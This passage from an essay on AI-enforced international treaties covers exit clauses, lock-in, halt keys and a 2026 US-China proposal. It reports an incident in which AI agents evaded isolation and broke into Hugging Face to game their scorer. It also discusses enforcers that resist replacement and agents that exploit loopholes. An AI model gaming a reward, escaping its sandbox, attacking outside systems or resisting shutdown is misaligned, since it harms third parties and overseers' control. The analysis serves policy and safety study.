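Helfer (2005) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States can promise more if they know they can leave when the promise turns out badly. A ban on leaving would discourage states that were not serious about complying from joining, but it would not hold a state determined to leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization some years earlier, although neither organization's founding treaty had an exit clause. They all returned within a few years, and the organizations treated them as if they had only been absent. Helfer (2019) explains in *Taking Stock of Three Generations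 of Research on Treaty Exit* that the Vienna Convention presumes a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause, but a government can ignore that presumption and stop complying.

### A treaty that keeps itself in force

An AI enforcer with its own weapons could take away that last option. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a single dominant power wants a constitution to last indefinitely, and it can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). It could proceed in four steps:

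1. Train the AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could run the country, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single attack destroys them all.
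4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working AGIs, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

MacAskill likens the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way. Each would also have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require researchers to become much better at reading an AGI's goals from its weights. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, because they would avoid the losses from war and economic conflict, but adds that they need not last indefinitely.

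The technical case for permanence is fairly strong if people can give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could keep a digital record of those goals intact for millions of years. If experience gradually changed the goals of individual AGIs, many copies with slightly different experiences could vote on each decision, so that random changes canceled out. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

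They define a feature of the world as locked in by an event if people could not have been confident beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial chance. This definition depends on what will probably happen rather than on what anyone has the power to change, so a treaty with an amendment clause could still cause lock-in. For example, two governments might keep the legal right to dismiss an AI enforcer but come to depend on it so heavily for their defense that neither ever would.

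Lock-in can also happen in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant power that first secures a few decades of stability, then uses that time to secure a few hundred years. It can spread its spending over time, wait for better technology, and decide later what to make permanent. MacAskill calls the point at which each period of control is long enough to secure a longer one "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government might use ten years in power to secure twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty.

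This makes irreversibility a reasonable objection even to a short treaty. Suppose states give an AI enforcer a five-year term and disband some of the forces it replaces. When the term ends, a state that wants to leave would be poorly defended until it had rebuilt its forces, so it agrees to another five years. By the next vote, it has disbanded more of them. The treaty could become permanent without any government having agreed to that.

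### Why a lasting treaty is harder to agree on

Permanence also makes negotiations harder. States have to settle the terms of a treaty before they can enforce it, and Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) shows that a long future makes a treaty easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. When governments care about distant benefits, the threat of losing them deters cheating. But better terms are also worth more to those governments, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

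Suppose the United States and China both want a cap on AI training but disagree over a detail worth 10 units a year to whichever side wins. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of winning depends on how long the treaty lasts:

| Length of the treaty | Value of winning 10 units a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 |
| 5 years | 43 |
| 20 years | 125 |
| Forever | 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 |

Suppose a government loses 30 units for each year without a treaty. If it is negotiating a five-year treaty, it should hold out for another year only if it sees roughly a 70 percent chance that the other side will give way. For a permanent treaty, a 15 percent chance is enough. Both governments can make this calculation, so both may wait.

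Fearon models the talks as a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede. Let the two sides divide a benefit of 1 unit a year, let d be the yearly difference between the better and the worse terms, let c₁ and c₂ be what each side loses in a year without a deal, and let r be the discount rate. If neither side gives way at the start, the average delay in years is

d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

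In one of Fearon's examples, d is 1, both costs are 5, and the discount rate r is 10 percent, which gives an average delay of one year. If r is 1 percent instead, the same formula gives an average delay of ten years.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If governments can compromise between those two deals and know each other's limits, most bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they do not know these limits, the models predict either quick agreement or long delay, depending on details that theorists have not settled. Fearon also cites case studies in which governments argued over the terms of agreements on trade, finance and arms more than they worried about cheating. Fearon admits that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over a treaty they do not expect to be able to enforce.

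If automatic enforcement by AI made cheating unprofitable, some of the difficulty would move from enforcement to bargaining. Governments might begin serious talks about treaties they now consider hopeless, and then argue harder over the terms because they expected those terms to hold.

States can avoid much of this by combining a short treaty with fast detection and automatic penalties. In Fearon's model, whether an agreement holds depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and respond to cheating. If an AI inspector cut that time to a tenth, an agreement would hold equally well among governments that discounted the future ten times as steeply. Deterring cheating would therefore depend less on the treaty lasting a long time, and its members could keep it short to make bargaining easier.

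### Weak threats and reasonable refusals

An easy exit limits any penalty that ends when a state leaves. Suppose sanctions take 10 units a month from a violator, the violation is worth 100 units, inspectors catch 90 percent of violations, and the violator gives notice on the day they catch it. With three months' notice, the violator expects to lose 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so it cheats, but twelve months' notice raises the expected loss to 0.9 × 120 = 108 units, so it complies. A state could also leave first and build the forbidden system once the treaty's penalties no longer apply to that state.

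A careful government has good reason not to sign a treaty it can never leave. If a treaty has a 1 percent chance of becoming intolerable each year, the chance is about 5 percent over five years and 63 percent over a century. The cause might be a new enemy outside the treaty, an enforcer that misreads a rule, or a discovery that makes the limits pointless. The longer a treaty is meant to last, the less its negotiators can know about the conditions it will face.

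The dilemma is real for treaties that rely on punishment, but weaker for those that rely on denial. A state that leaves with its data centers intact can start the forbidden work the next day. If it has to leave its chips behind, it is legally free to do that work but needs years before it can. Exit terms therefore have to cover what a state may take as well as how much notice it must give.

### Slow exit

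Long notice periods give the other members time to react and the departing state time to change its mind. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that they also attract members, who need not fear that a partner will suddenly leave to take advantage of them. The Paris climate agreement barred exit for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The country rejoined under his successor within four months. The delay kept the American absence short because an election fell within it, and it would do less to restrain a government that did not expect to lose power.

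The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice. During that year, the state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, under the supervision of the technical staff and the council. The other members could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. Scher and colleagues say these measures go further than any they readily found in past treaties. However, many investment treaties also impose obligations that continue after a state withdraws, protecting existing investments for another ten to twenty years.

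This design answers the objection that threats are weak when states can leave, but it greatly weakens the right to leave. A country would have to give up the machines that run its hospitals, companies and perhaps its army to regain the freedom to build better ones. A great power that had already decided to break with the treaty would probably refuse to hand them over, and the other states would then have to choose between letting it go and attacking it. For a weaker country, the clause would be much closer to a ban on leaving.

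### Sunset dates and renewal votes

A treaty that expires on a fixed date lets every member leave without accusing a rival or explaining an emergency. Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit the computing power that AI developers use for training. During those years, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

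Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond while the outsider was still building. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could catch up, so controls on the supply of chips could make a longer notice period acceptable.

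A known end date is a problem because everyone can prepare for it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, could end after 1936 if a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its designers were planning far larger battleships before the limits lapsed. AI companies could likewise buy chips and perfect their methods while waiting for restrictions to end. Inspectors would need to keep watching purchases and research until the last day.

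A treaty that uses license codes for chips must specify what the chips do when the codes run out. If the chips stop working, no member could let the treaty lapse without losing the use of them, so the end date would mean little. If they run without limits, members would have a strong reason to start a race as soon as the treaty ended. A sensible compromise would be to raise the limit in steps over a year or two while inspections continue. An enforcer that holds weapons would also have to return them in small, matched installments, which recreates the problem states faced when they handed the weapons over.

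Renewal votes protect the right to leave only if the treaty ends when members fail to agree. If it continues by default, a single member that benefits from it can keep the others in. But if every member has to approve each renewal, any member can demand a concession for its approval. Frequent renewals also reopen the bargaining that Fearon describes, though less is at stake in each round. Members can also give up this protection, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they made it permanent.

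### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Members could instead tie the end of a treaty to the danger it addresses. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparations the most accurate measure, but expects governments to disagree about how much progress is enough. A council of experts could decide, though its members might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the governments they advised.

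Companies would also aim to pass whatever test the treaty set, whether or not passing it made their systems safe. Finke describes a trial in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the trial to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits before the public trial would have done so too early. A rule that relaxed limits in the absence of AI accidents could instead leave them in place too long, because anyone who wanted to keep them could stage an accident.

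Finke sensibly proposes that the organization study the question before members settle the conditions, since members would know more after five years than at the start. But this gives a veto to any state that benefits from the limits and wants to keep them. The agreement's short term reduces the harm, because a state that blocks every proposed condition risks losing the whole agreement.

### Amendment instead of exit

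Members would have fewer reasons to leave if they could correct the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but it lets the United States and China agree on amendments and lets the technical staff adjust definitions and methods. This makes it more flexible than most arms control treaties. Members have never amended the Outer Space Treaty or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they have adapted the latter through conferences every five years.

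But a state that wants to amend a rule needs its rival's consent, and the rival may benefit from the rule as it stands. Amendment is useful for fixing mistakes that both states recognize, such as a computing limit that better algorithms have made too loose, but it does little for a state that has come to regret the whole agreement. That state needs a way to leave without its rival's consent, even if leaving is slow and burdensome.

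The enforcer would have to accept amendments too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against every source of change except those its founders approved, such as a democratic vote. For a treaty, the AGI's goal would be to enforce the current text, including its end date and amendment procedure, rather than the text governments first signed. This would answer most of the irreversibility objection, provided the AGI really had that goal and still recognized a valid vote decades later.

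### When permanence is the purpose

Some people want a treaty that nobody can leave. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many groups could agree to permanently rule out certain disasters, such as the use of weapons that could destroy civilization, because even one lapse would be too many. A society might also want to make basic human rights permanent, or to prevent any later government from locking in worse values. An exit clause would defeat the purpose of such rules.

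This argument is strong for a narrow ban whose reasons will not change, such as a ban on releasing engineered plagues. It is weaker for a cap of 10²⁴ operations on training runs, because within a few years better algorithms could make the cap too loose or safer methods could make it too strict. A ban that burdens all states about equally also leaves them less to bargain over, so the d in Fearon's formula is small and permanence causes less delay.

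Even then, the ban could last longer than its enforcer. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and no member has ever left it, although any could on three months' notice. It also has no enforcer, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. States could keep a permanent ban and appoint an AI enforcer for a limited term, after which they would have to agree on a new one. If they failed, the ban would remain in law but would be much easier to break. People who believe that one violation could end civilization may find a period without an enforcer unacceptable, and an enforcer without an end date is more consistent with their view. They would still have to persuade governments to accept that enforcer despite its mistakes.

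## The fear of an enforcer that cannot be stopped

A government might tolerate an enforcer that makes mistakes if somebody could stop it in time. The fear of a runaway enforcer covers four failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The table shows each one under a treaty that caps training runs.

| Failure | Example | Whether a halt key helps |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm acted on at machine speed | A faulty sensor reports a forbidden run, and the penalty arrives before anyone checks | Only if the response is slow or reversible |
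| Capture by one party | A government gains control of the software's updates and turns the system on a rival | Only if that government cannot block the halt |
| A literal reading that the rule's authors would reject | Under orders to prevent every forbidden run, the system cuts off a city's electricity | Yes, once people notice |
| Aims of its own | The system treats any attempt to replace it as a violation | Least of all, because the system has a reason to resist |

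An enforcer is captured when one government gains sole control of it, for example through the builder's backdoors discussed earlier, bribery or stolen keys. Treaty designers can make capture harder by letting fewer people alter or stop the system, but then fewer people can step in when it goes wrong by itself.

### The Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took automatic punishment to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a device that could destroy all human life, costing perhaps $10 billion. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

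A second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is closer to an enforced treaty. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act. A computer would follow world affairs and blow up the world if it detected a violation. This machine has an inspector, a rule and a response that needs no further decision, but one side imposes it without the other's agreement. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine and publish its own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. A treaty avoids this conflict because both sides accept the same code.

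Kahn's main objection to the Doomsday Machine also applies to a shared code. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) lists the six traits he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. Unless its programmers made an error, the machine would do well on the first five, but Kahn rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable" because a failure would kill too many people and nobody could intervene.

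Giving leaders a reliable switch would not have satisfied him. He thought the United States and NATO would refuse to spend billions on giving a few people that kind of power over the whole world, and that the Soviet Union might refuse too. So his objection covers capture as well as loss of control.

Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the machine. He believed that most leaders would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender. People made a similar choice when the danger was less extreme. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn said he had asked people to compare two nuclear forces. One was invulnerable but carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war, while the other was safe from accidents but could be defeated by a clever attack. Most people preferred the second.

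Governments that think this way would accept a weaker threat if it were safer. Kahn's objection is overwhelming when the enforcer has nuclear weapons, but much less convincing when the enforcer can only switch off chips.

### The false alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union automated its early warning of missile attacks but kept people between the alarm and the response. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received automated warnings that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he had orders to pass such warnings to the commanders who would approve a counterstrike. Petrov decided that the warnings were false and did not pass them on. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have hit.

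Physics Today gives his reasons. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, after a program that should have filtered out such readings failed.

Engineers could have automated part of Petrov's reasoning by making the system wait for ground radar. His argument about the number of missiles would have been much harder to automate safely. If a computer ignored every attack of five missiles or fewer, an enemy who learned of the rule could launch five missiles first without triggering a response.

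Still, the episode is weaker evidence for human judgment than it may seem. Petrov's commanders might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows whether passing it on would have led to war. He later said he had relied partly on a gut feeling, which could also lead an officer to dismiss a real alarm. Acting on a false alarm is much worse than missing a real one when the response is a nuclear strike, but the opposite may be true when the response is a one-day pause at a data center.

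Kahn's first machine would not have reacted to this alarm, because it responded to explosions instead of launches. An AI treaty could also delay enforcement until a violation had done visible harm, but by then the forbidden model would exist.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. These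 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they believed it would help the others.

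The inquiry was limited because it concentrated on one week, OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the company had not finished its own investigation. But the investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they point out a removal.

A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected to calling the agents "rogue" and blamed the break-in on a faulty reward in a task OpenAI had assigned. On this view, the break-in was more like an AI taking its instructions too literally than one pursuing its own aims. This fits the agents' goal fairly well, since they were seeking the score OpenAI had told them to pursue, but it doesn't explain why some sacrificed their own scores to help others. The distinction matters to engineers because a bad reward and an unwanted motive may need different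 repairs, though it would matter little to a country under attack from its own treaty's enforcer.

Treaty drafters could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake with the impossible tasks. No monitor can prove that there are no hidden data centers, so an enforcer ordered to guarantee that none exist could not succeed by permitted means. Ordering it to run specific checks at set intervals would be safer.

The break-in also weakens the idea, described earlier, that many copies of an AI could cancel out random errors by voting on each decision, because these errors were not random. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined, so a majority vote among them would have approved it. Voting is a much better safeguard if the copies cannot talk before they decide and do not all have the same flaw.

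#### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output anywhere on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room goes down.

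That is fast, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. In July, agents used their message board for more than two days before hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that automated monitoring at another leading AI company still missed many simulated attacks.

Control Room also works under easier conditions than a treaty's halt system would. OpenAI owns the computers, and nobody with authority over them gains when a safeguard fails. Stopping all output when the switch breaks is sensible in a laboratory, but under a treaty it would give a violator a reason to attack the halt system, because disabling it would end enforcement. A switch that stops a model's output also cannot recall a missile already in flight.

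### The halt-key problem

Within one country, the government can hold the power to shut an AI system down. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal officials order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. But no single government can hold that power over a system that is supposed to bind both it and its rivals.

Two rivals cannot simply share the power to halt the system, for the same reason that they cannot share a vote on penalties. If either can halt it alone, a violator will halt its own punishment. If both must agree, a wrongly punished state needs its rival's consent to stop the punishment.

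Bringing in other keyholders helps. Suppose five countries each hold a key, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving a justified halt and a 10 percent chance of approving an unjustified one. If they decide independently and any three keys are enough, the chance that a justified halt succeeds is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

The table compares this with other rules.

| Keys needed | Justified halt succeeds | Unjustified halt succeeds | Holders who can together disable enforcement | Holders who can together block every halt |
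|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 41% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 8% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.05% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three keys keeps both kinds of mistake below 1 percent. But any three holders who collude can disable enforcement whenever they like, and any three can keep a runaway enforcer going.

Real keyholders would also take sides. Suppose the United States and China hold two of the five keys, and the system wrongly punishes China. China votes for a halt and the United States votes against it, so China needs two of the other three votes. If those three keyholders are impartial, China gets the halt 97 percent of the time. If one of them is an American ally that always refuses, the chance falls to 81 percent, and if two are, China cannot get a halt. A guilty keyholder could likewise stop any penalty if two allies always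 voted with it. The choice of keyholders therefore matters more than the number of keys, and negotiators would probably argue about it as hard as they once argued about the veto.

A fast enforcer may not leave time for a vote to halt it. If each keyholder has a 70 percent chance of answering in time, a justified halt succeeds about 73 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. Governments could keep officials on duty day and night, but slowing the harsher penalties would be simpler.

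#### What a halt should stop

Halting some enforcers would do more damage than letting them run. If a system issues monthly license codes and a halt stops it from issuing any, every chip under the treaty will stop working within a month, including those of states that complied. A halt of such a system should postpone any harsher penalty but let the system keep issuing codes to everyone except the suspected site.

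This would also reduce a violator's reason to misuse the key. Its suspected site would stay off during the halt, so the violator could delay sanctions but not finish the forbidden run there. A wrongly accused state would lose the use of one site until judges ruled on the evidence. With so little at stake, the treaty could let a single keyholder pause harsher penalties for a few days and require three keys for a longer pause. It would need to limit repeated pauses, or a violator could postpone sanctions forever.

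None of this works unless the enforcer accepts the halt. Violators would try to forge a halt order or threaten keyholders into approving one, so the system would need some way to reject halts that are not genuine. A simple program could check for three valid digital signatures, but it could not tell whether someone had signed under threat. A more intelligent system might be able to tell, but then it would be deciding for itself which orders to obey. If it could also defend itself, like the lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, its defenses might also work against founders who had changed their minds and wanted to stop it.

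### Narrow and armed enforcers

A program that issues license codes does not need to be intelligent, because it only checks whether the inspector has reported a violation, then sends or withholds a code. Engineers from every member country could read it line by line. The program might contain a bug, or one government might take control of it, but it would have no aims of its own.

The AI inspector has to be much more capable than the simple program, but it needs no power beyond returning a verdict. If the inspector had aims of its own, it could do harm by giving false verdicts, but the damage would be limited to whatever the simple program could withhold. Keeping the intelligence and the power in separate systems protects better than any halt key, because the separation works even when nobody notices the problem.

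The treaty-following agents described earlier are narrower still, since they can only refuse to act. A wrong refusal is usually safer than a wrong attack, though not if the order was to defend a country's power grid. When these agents read a treaty literally, they are more likely to be too lenient than too strict. *Treaty-Following AI* counts among the main obstacles to AI treaties the risk that AI agents will exploit loopholes, with or without orders. A program that reads a rule too literally can block a harmless run or miss a disguised forbidden one. An armed AI with the goal of preventing forbidden runs could choose from many more methods, including some that its founders never thought to rule out.

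An enforcer with weapons also has to be intelligent enough to fight a state that resists, and hard to disable, because otherwise the violator would attack it first. Both qualities make the enforcer harder for its founders to stop. Its worst mistakes are permanent, whereas a program that wrongly withheld a code can send it the next day.

Wohlstetter quotes an argument by Kahn that supports the armed kind. Kahn thought that a small but certain punishment may be best for deterring criminals, but that a small risk of utter destruction may be better for deterring nations. Suppose a violation is worth 100 units to the state that commits it. A penalty of 1 million units deters it even if the chance of punishment is only 1 in 10,000. But if the system also punishes an innocent state once a century, wrongful punishment averages 10,000 units a year, a hundred times what the violation was worth. A penalty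 of 110 units would have to be almost certain to deter anyone, but with the same rate of mistakes, wrongful punishment would average only 1.1 units a year. If automatic enforcement can make punishment nearly certain, governments have much less need for the kind of threat Kahn described.

Even a narrow enforcer can do harm, because hospitals and air defenses may depend on the chips it switches off. Each country could keep some chips that need no code, but this would weaken the cap. One hundred H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 230 days, so inspectors would have to watch the exempt chips too.

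Against a state that uses hidden or unlocked chips, governments would still have to decide on sanctions or force themselves.

### Whether AI could be more dependable than officials

People who favor an armed enforcer can answer that human officials are hard to control too. Officials take bribes, fear for their careers and sometimes ignore orders. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could eventually be far more reliable than people. Developers could design it to care about its assigned goal and little else, whereas most people also want things like status and survival. Developers could also check it with the simulated crises and transparency tools described earlier.

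They also suggest ways to keep such a system reliable. For a high-stakes decision, an institution could brief several fresh copies of the original AI in different ways and see whether they reached the same answer. For routine work, it could often return each AI to a state that testers had already examined. If the copies kept disagreeing about an unfamiliar case, a cautious institution could choose a safe response and keep similar cases away from the AI.

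This is a serious reply, because researchers could test an enforcer more thoroughly than any army can test its officers. Petrov faced the false alarm of 1983 once, and nobody knew beforehand what he would do. Researchers could show a thousand copies of an enforcer the same alarm, with small variations, and count how many would strike.

But an officer who cared only about carrying out his orders would have passed the warning on. A dependable enforcer would have to weigh avoiding a mistaken war against punishing violations roughly as its founders would. Finnveden and colleagues admitted in 2022 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests this was still true four years later.

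An AI enforcer would also have to make far fewer mistakes than a human official to be equally safe, because every copy of a model has the same flaws and may act on them at the same moment. An official's bad judgment usually affects only one post.

Developers cannot yet show that kind of reliability. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as a goal to work towards. It warns that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation and nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was writing about training models under its own supervision. A safety case for an armed enforcer would also have to convince rival governments, including any that suspected the developer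 of wanting to capture it.

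## A US-China proposal of 2026 tested against the six reasons

Two rivals could each give the other the means to enforce a deal, instead of building an enforcer that both trust. Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes this approach. The project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story that runs year by year to 2040. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will take it.

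Kokotajlo explains the design in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid sudden bursts of progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and developers would publish nearly everything about how they train models. Companies in other countries would have time to catch up. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computers that the other had built since the deal was signed. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, so the plan needs no global regulator.

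### What each side would check

The checks begin with chips. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how both governments would license chip sales and send inspectors to the factories. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records, look for data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and then move the chips into licensed data centers that the other side could audit. The group expects to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

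That figure is more optimistic than the estimate by Koopmanschap and Barten, who thought about a million chips would stay unaccounted for, or 5 percent of the 20.2 million they counted. A million would be 1.5 percent if the world had about 67 million chips when the deal began. That total is plausible for 2029, but smugglers would also have had three more years to hide new chips.

Alexander reports that the group estimates a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. If research sped up in proportion to computing power, that project would take about 66 times as long as all the others together (98.5 ÷ 1.5). Work that took it ten years would then take the others less than two months. Kokotajlo uses this relationship to argue that anyone who fears the hidden project should fear an unrestrained race much more.

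The argument is sound, but the plan holds back the open projects and publishes their methods, which a hidden project could copy. The group's rough guess is that about two-thirds of new algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14 percent under the strictest alternative it considered, in which researchers could not leave the site. Governments would have to let the open projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of hidden projects they could not see.

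Data centers that serve customers would keep most of their work private but could run only approved models. Data centers that train new models would publish logs of their work as it happened, though not the models' weights. Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly visits by auditors because a company could misbehave between visits, or pass off dangerous work as harmless safety research. Competitors would read the logs too, and would have the expertise and motive to object.

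An AI inspector that returns only a verdict, like those described earlier, is optional in this design. Kokotajlo thinks the inspector would be most valuable if governments refused to publish their research.

The first stage would need no new technology. Inspectors could go to every data center and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off. This would be very expensive, because the chips would earn nothing while they were off. Kokotajlo thinks a crash program could build monitored data centers in 6 to 18 months. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

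The schedule looks tight. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the group's own assessment that core work on physical inspection, hidden signals and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

### What would happen after a breach

Almost every step after detection is political:

| Step | Who takes it | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish records of training and research | Monitoring devices | Yes |
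| Judge whether the work is dangerous | The government of the country where it happens | No |
| Protest, bargain or threaten tariffs | Other governments | No |
| Destroy the new computers | The rival government | The decision is political, but chips stop by themselves once codes stop arriving |
| Destroy the rival's computers in return | The government that lost its own | No, but both sides would expect it |

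In an example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American experts worry because safety tests take place before a model's release, and these systems would change afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

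If such a call failed and the danger seemed great enough, either government could destroy the other's new computers in two ways. First, the chips might need regular codes from the rival, much like the license codes described earlier. Second, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each government could then seize the other's data centers, and Kokotajlo expects the owners to wreck the chips before losing them. The plan uses both methods in case one fails. It also aims to avoid missile strikes on American or Chinese soil, which would be much more likely to start a war.

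Kokotajlo wants destruction to cause such large losses that no government would use it over an ordinary trade dispute. Losses that large also make the threat less believable. Suppose the American government expects a Chinese project to cause 5,000 units of harm if it succeeds, and expects to lose 1,000 units when China retaliates. It should act if it thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of success. After several years of growth, its data centers may be worth 4,000 units, and it should then act only if it thinks the chance is above 80 percent. Every year the deal succeeds, both countries have more to lose from ending it and more reason to tolerate a violation.

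Kokotajlo accepts this. In one future that worries the group, a new American president announces that superintelligence is now safe, and other governments don't stop it because they fear for their economies. Kokotajlo replies that the world would at least have gained several years to study the danger, which is true but falls short of enforcement.

### The six reasons in turn

Plan A would reduce distrust of the inspector, because rival companies, universities and foreign governments could all read the same logs and wouldn't have to rely on a single inspector to be impartial. Some distrust would shift to the devices that produce the logs, since a rigged device would mislead everyone who read them. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the rules of evidence and whoever settled disputes.

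The plan does less well against the fear of espionage. It protects the models' weights but publishes the research that a spy would want. Kokotajlo thinks Washington would lose little by this, because Chinese intelligence already obtains most American algorithms. If he is right, China would also gain little from access to them, which is one of the plan's main attractions for Beijing. The plan weakens the fear of espionage for commercial research but not for military computing, where verification methods that reveal only whether a state has complied would suit governments better.

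The proposal would nearly end the great-power exemption between the US and China. Each could disable the other's newest data centers without a vote or a court, using the kind of mutual switch that MIRI mentioned but left out of its draft treaty. Both would remain exempt from enforcement by most other countries. Alexander calls these other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Host countries would be an exception because they would physically control a great power's computers. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who else could destroy those computers.

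Of the six reasons, the designers worked hardest to answer irreversibility. A government could leave at any time, losing the computing power built under the deal but keeping what it had before. In the early years, that makes leaving a real option. But the scenario then has economies double every year. After five doublings, an economy would be 32 times as large, and if all that growth depended on the new computers, losing them would erase 97 percent of the economy. No government would choose that except in an emergency. The plan therefore weakens the objection at first, but the objection could return within a decade even if the terms stayed the same.

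Under Plan A, governments would keep nearly all their political discretion. They could still ignore a violation, overlook it in exchange for a concession, or punish it. They would therefore have little reason to fear losing that discretion, but the old commitment problem would remain largely unsolved.

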